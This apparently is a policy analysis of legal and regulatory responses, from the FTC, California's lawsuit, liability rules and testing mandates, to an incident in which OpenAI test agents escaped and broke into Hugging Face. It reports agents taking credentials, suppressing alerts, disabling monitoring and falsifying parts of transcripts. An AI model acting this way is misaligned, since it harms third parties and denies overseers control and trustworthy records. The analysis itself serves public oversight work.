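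### The FTC's unfairness test

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices. Since 1994 its statute has set three conditions for calling a practice unfair, and the break-in meets some of them more clearly than others.

| Condition | The FTC's likely argument | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers | Agents took credentials and private data, and a similar escape could do much more damage | Known losses to individuals are small, and Hugging Face is a business |
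| Consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury | Hugging Face's users had no idea the tests were happening | Some users had left their credentials exposed |
| Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury | OpenAI could have run the same tests with better isolation and monitoring | Developers need such tests to choose the right safeguards |

The FTC would probably have most trouble with the first condition. It has treated small businesses as consumers before, and the words "likely to cause" let it act before a disaster. But it would need evidence that serious injury was probable, not just conceivable.

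A deception case might be simpler. If OpenAI falsely told customers that it tested its models under strict control, the FTC would only have to show that the claim was misleading and mattered to customers.

Khan's FTC used both powers on AI. In July 2023 it formally demanded information from OpenAI about data security and about false statements ChatGPT had made about real people. The FTC had announced no charges against OpenAI by the time Khan left. In December 2023 it brought an unfairness case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. The Rite Aid case is the closest precedent for Khan's argument, because the FTC objected to a company's failure to test and monitor an AI system that hurt people.

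In September 2024 the FTC announced five more cases. Four concerned exaggerated claims, such as DoNotPay's advertisements for a "robot lawyer". The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented in that case because they thought the FTC was punishing a company for what others might do with its tool. The agency cancelled the Rytr order in December 2025, when Ferguson was chairman, which shows that the FTC's use of its power can shrink quickly when the majority of commissioners changes.

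The remedies are also limited. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in 2021 the Supreme Court restricted its power to recover money for victims. Khan said this could create "a real deterrence problem" (Crawford, 2023, *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I*). An order to change a company's behaviour must also be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring the medical company LabMD to adopt reasonable data security, because it did not specify what the company had to do. To write an order on containing AI agents, the FTC would need to know what good containment looks like.

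Ferguson now agrees with much of Khan's first claim. According to a Reuters story carried by Arab48, he said the authorities could address some AI risks under existing law, and that companies might be liable if they told agents to run cybersecurity tests that ended in real intrusions. Mediafax's *SUA deschid o investigație majoră asupra OpenAI și Anthropic* reports that his agency plans to question executives in its investigation of the industry. The investigation may not be a response to the break-in, since NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* says it began before OpenAI disclosed its involvement.

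### California's suit against OpenAI

California tested Khan's first claim on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

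Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and obstructing the state's investigation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

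OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, and its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The company can argue that the scale of the attack surprised everyone. Hugging Face's own chief executive said it felt "very weird and unprecedented", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But a court does not have to find that OpenAI could have predicted a message board with 1,200 agents on it.

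The size of the penalties is hard to predict. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named. If a court counted 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million Californians who had seen a misleading safety claim, the total would be $5 billion.

A court order could matter more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that a judge could make OpenAI improve its monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement might prevent that fuller account from emerging. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident.

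Courts can also use nuisance law to make companies pay for prevention. California courts used it to make former sellers of lead paint fund its removal from homes. But lead paint remains a hazard until it is removed, whereas OpenAI has already tightened its sandboxes and monitoring, so the state will have to show that the danger continues. It has some recent evidence. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

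OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. Although this is a weak defence of OpenAI, it is a reasonable criticism of using lawsuits as policy, because an order against OpenAI would not bind Anthropic or Google. OpenAI alone would bear the burden of extra caution unless its rivals changed too.

No court has ruled on the claims. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta was still defending the suit in his newsletter on 22 November. Eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, but *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains that those cases concern ChatGPT's risks to children and other vulnerable users.

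### Harms too large or too hard to trace

Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. The prospect of paying damages can make a company careful beforehand, and an injunction can stop a dangerous practice early. Neither works well for a catastrophe whose damages the company could not pay.

Suppose an accident would cause $1 trillion in damage, and a lab has $50 billion in assets. A precaution that costs $200 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, saving society an expected $1 billion a year. But the lab can lose only $50 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected $50 million a year, and it has no financial reason to take it.

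The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making AI companies pay extra when they cause an accident that could have been much worse. If 50 incidents like the Hugging Face break-in happened for every $1 trillion catastrophe, charging $20 billion per incident would cover the full risk, and the lab in the example could pay it. But nobody knows the real ratio. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual loss, so if Hugging Face lost $10 million, a court would probably award less than $100 million in punitive damages.

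Mandatory insurance would help with medium-sized accidents. The nuclear industry, one of Khan's models, has to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund, but federal law caps its total liability, so victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap.

Proving causation was fairly easy in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had records. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI's agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. An attacker who ran a downloaded model on private computers might leave no transcripts. Responsibility can also be divided, since OpenAI could argue that exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software contributed to the damage.

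Legislators could require labs to keep secure logs, or presume that a lab was at fault if it had none. Either would add to existing law, and Khan writes in her essay that Congress "will need to legislate".

### Mandatory testing without a licence

Khan wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced AI, independent supervision and breaking up the AI giants. She cites national banks, dangerous medicines and nuclear materials as precedents. All three require permission in advance, but Khan doesn't say whether a lab would have to wait for its test results, or what would happen if a model failed. If a failed test blocked release, the testing requirement would in effect be a licensing requirement, with the same risk of protecting incumbents.

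Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, makes the fixed-cost argument against mandatory audits and recommends liability instead, since liability grows with the harm a product does. The columnist is right about fixed costs but overrates liability, because defending a lawsuit also has fixed costs and a start-up with few assets has the least to lose from a large judgment.

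The government could reduce the burden on small developers by running the tests itself and charging developers in proportion to revenue. Suppose five developers earn $50 billion, $20 billion, $5 billion, $500 million and $50 million a year, and testing costs $10 million for each. A levy of about 0.066% of revenue would raise the $50 million needed. The largest company would pay $33 million, and the smallest would pay $33,000 instead of $10 million, a fifth of its revenue. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and critics worry that the regulator now depends on the industry's money.

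A firm deadline would limit delays, since a developer could release its model if officials had not objected in time. A company that adapts an already tested model could test only its changes. Publishing the testing methods would help newcomers prepare, though officials would need to keep some test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

The break-in exposes a different problem with mandatory testing, because it happened during a test. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability before release, as a testing law would require, and it removed safeguards to get a better measurement. Requiring more tests could therefore cause more escapes, so a testing law would also have to regulate how labs run the tests or provide secure public facilities. A shared facility would suit small developers best, since they are least able to build their own.

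### Who supervises, and who owns the victim

METR's investigation shows why Khan insists on independence. OpenAI invited three investigators for a total of six days, set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was very forthcoming, but acknowledges that, while editing the report, it considered whether companies might stop inviting outsiders.

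A bank examiner doesn't have this worry, because the bank cannot refuse entry. Amodei also compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, so he and Khan disagree less about access than about who should appoint the supervisors and who can dismiss them. METR wants more than occasional invitations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

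Khan's case for break-ups has less to do with the incident. She wants to prevent the conflicts of interest that arise when a dominant company controls a critical technology, its inputs and its distribution. But the agents escaped because OpenAI contained and monitored them badly. Separating cloud computing from AI models would not have stopped the agents, and a lab with different owners could make the same mistakes.

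Khan's concern about ownership applies better to the later deal in which a major chip supplier agreed to buy the victim. She asked federal and state enforcers to scrutinise such relationships. Enforcers could challenge the purchase under merger law, but they would have to show that it threatened competition, and the loss of a likely plaintiff against OpenAI would not be enough.
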